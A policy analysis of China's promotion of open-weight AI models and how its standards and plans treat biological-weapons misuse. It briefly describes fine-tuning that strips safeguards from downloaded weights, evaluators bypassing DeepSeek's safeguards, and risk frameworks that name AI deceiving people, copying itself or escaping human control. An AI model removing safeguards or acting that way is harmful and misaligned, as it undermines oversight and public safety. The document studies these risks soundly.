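# China's support for open-source AI and its treatment of biological weapons risk

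## Open weights, biological misuse and how China makes AI rules

China's government promotes AI models that anyone can download, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their main suppliers. Since 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee has also warned that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Would-be attackers can download these models too, which raises the question of whether China limits any downloads for that reason.

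Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing models, "whether through legal or other means". He inferred from the steady run of releases that officials had not seen an unacceptable risk in the leading models. The inference is fair, but it leaves open whether officials considered the biological danger and found it small, or never considered it. In Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Webster and his colleagues wrote that government support had played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open models, but that nothing guaranteed this support would continue.

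### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online for the public to copy, while the developer of a hosted service keeps them on its own servers and lets people send requests through a website or a programming interface.

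Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, points out that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined people can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version if it finds a fault, but it cannot repair copies it no longer controls, and users can ignore the new version.

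Once a model's weights are released, people can also run it on their own machines without the filters, monitoring and account checks that run on the developer's servers. A hosted service can screen questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and it can close the account of someone who keeps asking about pathogens. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) gives the example of the American company Anthropic, which classifies content in real time in high-risk fields, including biosafety.

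Developers train refusals into a model's weights, so a model trained to refuse requests about weapons will at first refuse them on anyone's computer. But anyone who has the weights can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards. The underlying knowledge can remain after the refusals are gone, which is why some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. According to the same review, this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques on the open models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm still fell short of its threshold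 for high capability.

No one has a dependable general fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) includes among its priorities methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from open models and tests of whether someone could easily train it back in. Developers and governments can therefore reliably control a model only before its weights go online. A rule that took effect only after someone misused the model would come too late to withdraw it.

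Hardware requirements somewhat limit who can run open models. Webster notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. But users can rent computing power from a cloud company, and smaller models need far less.

Open release has benefits that explain much of its appeal to governments. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university or small company that could never afford this can adapt an open model for a minority language or for medical notes. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its records there. Outside researchers can look for flaws. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to weigh these benefits against the danger, which is to assess "marginal risk", or how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This test can miss a large increase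 in risk that builds up over many releases, each of which adds an acceptable amount.

Most of these models are open-weight but not fully open source. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and data, under a licence that places few or no limits on use. Bengio and colleagues class DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, as open-weight. In Chinese policy texts, "open source" usually covers both. The distinction makes little difference to misuse, since the weights are what an attacker would run. It matters more for checking whether a developer left dangerous biology out of the training data. Outsiders could see this if the data were published, but with only the weights they have to test the model and guess.

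### What AI can add to a biological attack

Biological misuse here means using AI to help make, obtain or spread a harmful biological agent. Two kinds of AI system can help with this in different ways.

A general model, such as the one behind a chatbot, works mainly in language. It can explain a technique, set out the steps of a project and suggest why an experiment failed. It can also provide some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up in the laboratory. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Newer models have long since overtaken o3.

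Even with a model that scores well on test questions, an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures. Some experts think these barriers remain high for novices. To measure how much AI helps, researchers run "uplift studies", which compare a group using a model with a group using, say, only the internet. Early studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants and the models soon became outdated. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks related to acquiring a weapon. Such evidence will probably remain limited, because a realistic experiment could itself break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead use harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Experts also disagree about whether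 AI helps beginners more than trained biologists, who can now work faster.

A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data such as protein or genome sequences. It produces designs, such as a new protein, whereas a general model produces explanations or plans. Researchers have used one to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Many such designs fail when built, so the user needs a laboratory to find the ones that work. For now, this makes the tools most useful to people who already have training. The distinction between the two kinds of model is weakening, since general models can increasingly operate design tools for users who type requests in ordinary language.

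Safeguards are much rarer on biological design tools than on chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguard. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Restricting only downloadable chatbots would not affect any of these tools.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, a defence that works equally well whether the customer got advice from a hosted service, a downloaded model or a textbook. Strong screening weakens the case for limiting model downloads but doesn't remove it.

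### Who makes the rules

The National People's Congress (China's legislature) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large national AI plans. The ministries and agencies below it issue most of the rules that apply specifically to AI.

The most important of these is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it close access to the top leadership. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US–China summit of May 2026, Sheehan calls it the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI regulations. For most of its time regulating AI, its chief concern was political content. Over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of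 AI agents. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the CAC's lead might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content, but by Sheehan's account it hasn't.

Other agencies also work on AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates it across government, although officials have never announced that role. The Ministry of Science and Technology helped lead work on the early plans and ethics principles, and now mainly advises the leadership and funds research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them.

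TC260, the standards committee whose warnings raised the question about weapons, works under the CAC. It cannot make law, but it brings in experts from companies, universities and research institutes to draft technical standards. It has recently set up a working group on AI safety and security.

### Which documents bind anyone

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators issue narrow rules for particular technologies and base them on older laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Readers therefore need to check the legal rank of any Chinese document about AI.

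The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the upper ranks, placing laws above the State Council's administrative regulations and those regulations above the rules of ministries and agencies. A separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), determines the force of standards. Neither law covers technical documents or policy plans.

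| Document | Who issues it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The penalties that the law sets |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Penalties in the regulation or in the law behind it |
| Departmental rule | Ministries, the CAC and similar agencies | Penalties in the rule or in the law or regulation behind it |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | A ban on selling or providing the product or service; civil liability, penalties under other laws and, in serious cases, prosecution |
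| Recommended national standard | The national standards authority, from a committee's draft | No direct penalty; civil liability if a company has announced that it follows the standard and then falls short |
| Technical document | TC260 or its secretariat | No direct penalty |
| Policy plan | State Council or ministries | No direct penalty for a company |

A national law can mention AI without placing much of a duty on developers. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the article sits in a chapter about what the state will do: support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. A developer would struggle to violate it. The data laws, by contrast, carry fines, which Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance vendor, puts at up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual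 revenue under the Personal Information Protection Law and up to 10 million yuan under the Data Security Law.

Most of China's binding AI regulation consists of departmental rules, including the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services offered to the public. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, an agency may not use these rules to add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC would need such a basis to require a licence for releasing weights.

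A mandatory standard similarly depends on higher texts. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), its measures on mandatory national standards, each standard needs a department to enforce it and a law, regulation or departmental rule that lets that department act against violators. China already has a mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated content.

The formal ranking understates the pressure that lower-level documents put on companies. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes TC260's practice guides as practical guidance and not binding regulation, which is formally correct. But the CAC requires public AI services to be registered and tested before launch, and technical standards set out what the tests contain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a more realistic description for a company that wants its chatbot approved. It introduced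 its translation of TC260's requirements for generative AI by describing the oversight processes in them as ones that Chinese companies "must adopt".

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose first two editions came out in 2024 and 2025, is nonbinding guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. A warning in the Framework is therefore reasonable evidence of where rules may go, but it is not evidence that a limit exists today. Private pressure is harder to judge, because an official could phone a company and ask it to hold a model back without any published record of the call.

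### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for accidents, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese officials can use *anquan* for either or both, as well as for political content. Sheehan and Singer warn that the word often blurs the line between extreme risks and a much wider set of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive speech.

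Translators render the Chinese word *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses both, with "AI safety risks" in its opening lines and "equal emphasis on development and security" in its first principle. CSET's translation of the generative AI requirements has "safety" in the title, where other English versions have "security". The word is also ambiguous in biology, where *shengwu anquan* covers both biosafety, the prevention of accidents, and biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate harm.

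This matters to anyone looking for a limit on biological grounds, because a Chinese company can report that its model passed an *anquan* assessment when the assessors may never have asked it about a pathogen. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because the Party's political goals remain at its centre. That is a judgement about values, but the documents give it some support. The requirements that CSET translated name more than 30 safety risks, including algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, and give guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

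## How open source became national AI policy, 2017 to August 2025

China's State Council made open source a principle of national AI policy in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. Its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The last of the plan's four basic principles is headed "Open-Source and Open" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

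Under that heading, the State Council asked companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share the results. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to share with each other, and China to take an active part in AI research worldwide. Later parts of the plan describe projects that apply this principle. The government would promote open-source platforms for AI software and hardware, and leading companies would build some of them and help smaller firms grow.

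"Open source" here meant code and tools, since there were hardly any large language models to release. The most important tools were deep-learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models, such as Google's TensorFlow, Facebook's PyTorch and PaddlePaddle, which the Chinese search company Baidu had released in 2016. A framework contains nothing learned from data, so someone who downloads one still needs data, computing power and expertise to build a model that can answer a question about a pathogen. The State Council therefore had little reason in 2017 to see a biological danger in its support for open source. Its list of problems AI might cause included changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy and strains on international relations.

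### Open source as a defence against dependence

By 2017, Chinese officials had been using open source to reduce their reliance on American software for well over a decade. *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) traces the policy back to Red Flag Linux, a government-funded project of the early 2000s meant to replace Microsoft Windows. In 2014 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promoted OpenStack, an open-source system for cloud computing, among state-owned companies.

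American sanctions made the policy more urgent. Huawei lost its licence to use Google's Android system in May 2019 and put more effort into its own open-source system, HarmonyOS. In June 2020, students at Chinese universities that the United States had blacklisted for military ties lost access to MATLAB, a standard programming tool for engineers. That month, China set up OpenAtom, its first open-source software foundation. According to slides from MERICS (2021), a German research institute on China, the ministry chose Gitee in August 2020 as the country's independent alternative to GitHub, the American site where most of the world's programmers share code.

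Open source suited a country in this position because published code largely escaped US export controls. Chinese developers could keep using foreign code, and they could also copy it and build domestic replacements. Those replacements were still far behind. Arcesati and Meinhardt cite a comparison of GitHub projects in which PaddlePaddle trailed TensorFlow by a factor of eight.

The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, brought open source into the country's main economic programme. In CSET's translation, the government promises to build "open-source algorithm platforms such as deep learning frameworks" as part of its research on new AI. In a chapter on the digital economy, it also promises to support open-source communities, improve legal and intellectual property rules for open source, and encourage companies to publish their source code and hardware designs. The table that contains the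 promise about frameworks also lists research on biosafety technologies under genetics and biotechnology, without linking it to AI.

In November 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for the software industry that promised to build open-source communities with international influence, according to Xinhua's *China releases development plan for software sector* (2021). TechRadar's *China set to embrace open source in new software push* puts the target at two or three communities and lists the weaknesses the ministry saw in China: too few open-source foundations, too little control of the underlying technology, a weak open-source culture and not enough policy support. The government therefore had reason to think that China would gain a lot from openness and give away little.

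### From Llama to DeepSeek R1

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Both events shocked Chinese AI developers, and many laboratories responded by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, or on its design. As under the older software policy, Chinese developers were using foreign technology that anyone could download, but now they were downloading trained models, which contain knowledge as well as code.

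Chinese developers did not depend on Llama for long. Stanford HAI dates the first release in Alibaba's Qwen family to April 2023, and by the end of 2024 both Alibaba and DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, had strong open-weight models of their own. Their licences still limited how some of these models could be used. Alibaba allowed only research use of two versions of Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, which it released in December 2024.

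DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters (individual weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for each small piece of text it processes, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. DeepSeek also trained smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, to imitate R1's reasoning. It built some of these on Qwen and others on Llama, so some versions of the model that made China's reputation in open AI had an American base. The smaller models gave people with ordinary equipment much of R1's ability.

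Users liked R1 because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many tasks, though it was neither the first strong Chinese open model nor the best for every purpose. Investors were alarmed that a Chinese start-up could do so much with so little computing power, and the American chip company Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value in US stock market history.

Other companies became more willing to release models after R1. DeepSeek had published R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, and in April Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's best-known advocates of closed models, yet the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes a mix of established open-source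 companies, newcomers and companies "changing course entirely". Hugging Face has an interest in open release because it is the main site where developers share models, but Baidu's reversal fits its description.

R1 also changed the politics of AI in China and the United States. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success, according to Stanford HAI. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention. Officials then adopted the models quickly, and a March 2025 report counted at least 72 local government agencies that had built them into their systems. US policymakers had been debating the risks of open models, but in July 2025 the White House described such models as a strategic asset. Evaluators had found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to bypass, but companies and politicians focused mostly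 on its price and performance.

### How widely people use Chinese open models

Estimates of China's share of the open-model field range from 17% to 60% because researchers count different things. Stanford HAI's figure covers all downloads from Hugging Face. About half of those are of models from individuals or from groups with no clear home country, which lowers every country's share (Hugging Face, 2026). The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a count of popular new models only. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a state media article, gives a more recent share based on Hugging Face's data.

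Two other counts come closer to measuring use. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a Korean think tank's study of which models local developers had adapted. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers the models that scientists chose for research papers. The figure used here is based on papers that used a single model family.

| What was counted | Period | Chinese share | US share | Source |
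|---|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Stanford HAI |
| Downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | The Decoder |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | The year to spring 2026 | 41% | – | Guangming Online |
| New models from South Korean accounts, by the model they adapt | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% | Ma |
| Open-weight models in single-family research papers | Study of August 2026 | 60.5% | – | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

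Chinese models were the basis of 1.2% of new releases in South Korea in 2023, 22% in 2025 and almost half in 2026.

Qwen accounts for most of the growth. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), its total downloads passed Llama's in September 2025, at about 325 million, and reached 942 million by March 2026, nearly twice Llama's total. In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Hugging Face's lower count of 2.045 billion for the year so far, which is still nearly five times the 418 million that Hugging Face counted for Google. Alibaba also claims that more than 300,000 models have been adapted from Qwen. TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) cites a figure from Hugging Face's report that is about half that, just over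 150,000.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people could misuse a model. One automated system can download the same file many times, while a company that downloads a model once can serve it to millions of people. Small models also account for much of the total. *The ATOM Report* ranks Qwen first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with 44% of downloads, and DeepSeek first among those above 250 billion, with 47%. The largest models are the most likely to give useful help with difficult biology, and Chinese companies have had little American competition at that size. According to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, the largest Chinese open model released in each month of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in most months. CCPIT notes that parameter count is only a rough guide to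 ability.

More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to Hugging Face figures reported by TMTPost. The MIT and Apache licences do not restrict what a model may be used for. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, modified the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model only to require very large commercial users to credit the company. A ban on weapons work would do little to deter an attacker, but it would have shown that the developer had considered the subject.

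### Why companies and the state favour open release

The best-documented motive is the state's wish to depend less on American suppliers. The 14th Five-Year Plan makes technological self-reliance a strategic support for national development and promises open-source frameworks in the same part. Arcesati and Meinhardt quote the industry ministry's description of Gitee as an "independent, open-source hosting platform for China". Analysts at OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, describe open source as part of an effort to remove foreign code that Chinese users cannot control. They also think open source helps China spread the cost and risk of developing new technology.

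However, open source also makes Chinese developers dependent on foreign tools and research, and they would lose out if developers generally shared less. MERICS (2025) listed China's future place in the global open-source community as a vulnerability of its AI industry, along with its limited access to advanced chips.

The 2021 software plan and the State Council's 2025 opinions on AI also call for open-source projects with international influence, and Chinese diplomats offer open models to poorer countries as development aid. Whether Beijing expects political influence in return is a matter of inference. Stanford HAI suggests Beijing might gain such influence, especially where foreign users run Chinese models on Chinese-hosted infrastructure.

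Evidence of companies' motives comes mostly from researchers who have followed the industry. Before large language models arrived, Arcesati and Meinhardt found that technology companies published their code to promote their brands, attract and keep talented staff, and draw developers to their platforms. Stanford HAI says today's model developers similarly see open release as a way to earn credibility with researchers worldwide. Some also simply believe in open source. It is harder to document that companies hoped to attract investors. Venture capital firms did back Chinese open-source start-ups before 2021, and several makers of open models have since been valued at billions of dollars, but neither fact shows that openness attracted the investment.

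Companies also hope to make money indirectly. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and a business that adopts Qwen for free may later pay Alibaba to run it. The start-ups DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with customers who use their own computers or another company's.

That arrangement is the basis for a popular explanation that Chinese companies release models openly because they lack the chips to serve large numbers of users themselves and so let others do it. The chip shortage is well documented, but its connection to open release is an inference. It is also an incomplete explanation, because Alibaba has plenty of infrastructure by Chinese standards and releases more models than almost anyone. Stanford HAI uses the shortage mainly to explain why Chinese developers design their models to need less computing power.

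These motives would lead to different responses to a warning about biological risk. A company that releases weights because it is short of chips might stop once it had enough. The state's interest in self-reliance and foreign influence will last longer, and limiting releases would set back both. Stanford HAI still thinks that a serious AI incident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly. So far, Beijing has supported open-model developers more through favourable conditions than through direct subsidies, although some local governments have begun to offer money.

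### The Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government presented open source to the rest of the world as a public benefit. The English text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good". The plan's 13 clauses are addressed to "all parties" and create no legal duties.

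Clause 5 contains nearly all of the plan's material on open source. In it, the government calls for cross-border open-source communities, "secure, reliable open-source platforms" and open sharing of basic resources, so that more people can afford to develop and use AI. The clause never mentions models or weights. Its two examples of what developers should share are technical documentation and API documentation, and a company could publish both while keeping its weights private. The plan gives clear political support to open source but contains no commitment to release the weights of powerful models.

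The same clause calls for an "open-source compliance system" and for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. In software, compliance usually means following licences and respecting copyright, and it probably means that here. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative, launched at the same event, which stresses respect for intellectual property. The plan gives no detail about the safety guidelines, which could cover dangerous models but could equally be about malicious code.

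Clause 5 of the plan ends with a call for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" is the closest the plan comes to a limit on what people should share. An official could cite it to keep a dangerous biological model off the internet, or to protect military technology or commercial secrets. The plan doesn't define the word or assign anyone to decide what counts as sensitive.

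Several clauses concern developing countries. Clause 4 promises to support the "Global South", mainly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in developing AI that suits their own conditions. Clause 11 makes the United Nations the main channel for closing the digital technology gap between rich and poor countries. Clause 12 asks the leading AI countries to help with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets, and to build platforms through which countries can recognise each other's safety assessments. Stanford HAI reads this part of Chinese diplomacy as an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models, and clause 2's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" supports that reading.

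In clause 10, which covers safety, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists timely risk assessment, a system for testing and evaluating AI, controls matched to the level of risk, shared information about threats, and preparation for emergencies. These are sensible measures for almost any danger, but nothing in the clause links testing to release, so a developer could follow all of it and still publish a model's weights before anyone had tested them. The only measure aimed directly at misuse is a system for tracing the use of "AI services", which would not cover copies of a model that people run on their own machines.

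The Action Plan does not mention biological or any other weapons, and it sets no conditions on releasing model weights. Its closest reference to biology is the word "biodiversity", in a clause on energy and the environment.

This omission is weak evidence about what Chinese officials believed. TC260 had warned about AI and weapons ten months earlier, and it addressed the risks of open-source models in Framework 2.0 less than two months later. A diplomatic text meant to win support from foreign governments was also an unlikely place to discuss pathogens. The omission does show that the government was willing to promote open source worldwide without mentioning the danger its own experts had described.

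### The AI Plus opinions, August 2025

A month later, the State Council gave open source concrete support at home. Its "opinions", a type of policy document that instructs ministries and local governments, aim to spread AI through almost every part of the economy. The targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council, 2025, translated by CSET) include usage rates for AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

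Clause 11 is entirely about open source. Unlike the Action Plan, it names models, along with tools and datasets, as things that open-source communities should gather and make available. It also calls for ways to evaluate and reward contributions to open-source AI. In the most specific measure, the State Council encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' course credits and to recognise it among the achievements of teaching staff. A young researcher who helps build a public model could then gain some of the career benefit that normally comes from publishing papers. The clause also supports companies, universities and research institutes that try new ways of using open-source technology, and it aims for projects with international influence.

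It contains no budget, but a separate clause promises more financial support and long-term investment for AI in general, and open-source developers can presumably compete for some of it. A section on global cooperation repeats the Action Plan's description of AI as an international public good and calls for making AI technologies open-source and accessible, partly to help the Global South.

In the shorter sections on regulation and security, the State Council promises to work on legislation and improve the existing systems for assessing and registering AI. It names three technical risks: models whose workings nobody can inspect, false answers presented as fact, and algorithmic bias. It also calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, with stricter or looser management depending on the type and level of risk. The opinions do not mention biological or other weapons and set no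 conditions on releasing model weights. An agency could later issue a rule on dangerous models under these general headings, but the State Council does not ask for one.

The opinions present biology as a field for growth. The State Council wants faster development of large scientific models, more open scientific datasets and closer work between AI and biomanufacturing, which uses living cells to make products such as medicines and chemicals. These goals could bring medical benefits. They also favour biological design tools and their training data, but the opinions do not distinguish ordinary biological data from the small part that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

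Later policy kept the emphasis on open source. A follow-up plan for industry, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, aims for a "globally leading open-source and open" ecosystem and, in the same sentence, promises to strengthen the governance of safety and security.

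## How official frameworks and standards came to name open release and weapons misuse, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, TC260 told companies that offer generative AI to the public to watch for its use in creating biological or chemical weapons. The warning is in one sentence of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that set out the safety assessment companies should submit when registering a chatbot. The same sentence covers malware and AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. TC260 set no test or procedure for any of these dangers.

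By September 2025 the committee had written far more about weapons and had begun to discuss the dangers of open models, but it mostly warned about the two separately. The national standard developed from the February document doesn't mention weapons.

### Framework 1.0, September 2024

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. The document lists risks, technical countermeasures, wider governance measures and guidelines for developers, service providers and users. A table at the end matches each risk with measures against it.

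TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, among the risks of AI. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Those verbs cover most of the steps from an idea to an attack, so the warning covers more than chatbots that repeat textbook facts. The framework does not single out biology, distinguish chatbots from biological design tools, or give evidence of how much existing models could help.

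Four of the countermeasures bear on weapons:

- Developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data.
- AI services should offer only what suits the user's actual purpose, without features that people might abuse.
- Developers and providers should get better at tracing the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction.
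- Anyone who supplies AI models abroad should comply with export controls. TC260 does not explain whether posting weights on a public website counts as supplying them abroad.

Only the training-data measure would still work after the public had downloaded a model. Yet TC260's table lists only end-use tracing and limits on services for the weapons risk, and lists the training-data measure for improper content and data leaks. This may be careless cross-referencing, but a company that looked up weapons in the table would miss the measure most useful for an open model.

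Framework 1.0 presents open source as a remedy for the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. TC260's response includes making AI technologies available "under open-source terms". Chinese officials had long argued for open-source software on the same grounds. The framework places this argument under *anquan*, which in this clause means a secure supply of technology.

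TC260 came closest to addressing a danger of open models in a clause about reuse. Developers often build applications by adapting a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, and a security flaw in that model can pass to everything they build on it. People use most open models this way, but the clause doesn't mention open models. It covers inherited flaws, not people who alter a model to do harm. The table's two measures for this risk are protecting a running model from tampering and controlling the output of personal information and important data. Neither would help a developer find a flaw in a model it had downloaded.

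The committee also lists the theft of a model's weights as a risk. It cites lost intellectual property, leaked business secrets and unreliable output, but not use of the stolen model as a weapon.

The ten guidelines for developers include regular safety tests on varied questions, as well as written reports and plans for improvement. TC260 does not name biology as something to test, or ask for a satisfactory result before release. One of the governance measures is closer to a checkpoint, because it would have AI systems registered once their "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a threshold, and would require safety protections from the design stage onwards. A regulator could add a biological test to such a register. But TC260 does not set the threshold, name an authority to run the register, or say what should happen when a developer releases a powerful system openly.

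### Framework 2.0, September 2025

The second edition came out on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the 2025 Action Plan had promoted open source internationally. According to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it is a TC260 technical document. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei as contributors. The drafters therefore had first-hand knowledge of open release, and at least one had a commercial interest in it.

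Open models were one of the reasons for the revision. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reports that the preface describes recent progress as "beyond expectation" and cites powerful reasoning models and efficient, open-source lightweight models as examples. The lightweight models had made AI much easier to deploy. DeepSeek's R1 and the smaller models derived from it fit these descriptions closely.

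The weapons clause now explains how a model might help an attacker. Developers train models on broad collections of data, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the user's question. TC260 warns that extremists or terrorists could exploit these abilities to acquire know-how and even to make and use such weapons, which would weaken existing controls and threaten peace in every region.

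TC260 calls this risk a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons, meaning that dangerous knowledge gets past the controls meant to contain it. The Framework treats the possibility of an AI system escaping human control as a separate risk. Sheehan and Singer regard the clause as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. Jiang reports slightly weaker wording, that the data "may include" such knowledge.

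Biology also comes up in a new passage on research ethics. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 expects ethical problems in fields such as biology and genetics as AI makes biological information more widely accessible. That could include information useful to an attacker, but the passage is about the conduct of science and is separate from the discussion of weapons.

TC260 now describes two dangers of open models. Flaws in an open model can spread and grow as other developers adapt it, a point that extends the clause on reuse in Framework 1.0. Open foundation models also make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models,'" a form of deliberate abuse that Framework 1.0 did not recognise. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

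The technical measures are much less developed than the warnings. On weapons, TC260 repeats, almost word for word, its 2024 instruction to keep sensitive data out of training. On open models, it proposes that "the assessment of security flaws propagation" from foundation and open-source models "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer rightly find this unsatisfying, since nothing in the proposal would stop a criminal from retraining a model. The Framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations in which an AI system escapes human control, but neither would affect a downloaded copy.

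TC260 also rewrote its practical guidance. Framework 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users, while Framework 2.0 has more than 30 measures arranged by stage, from research and development to everyday use. According to Geopolitechs, these include being able to return to an earlier version of a model during development, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs and watermarking output during operation. The measures for operation suit a chatbot but would not cover downloaded copies of a model.

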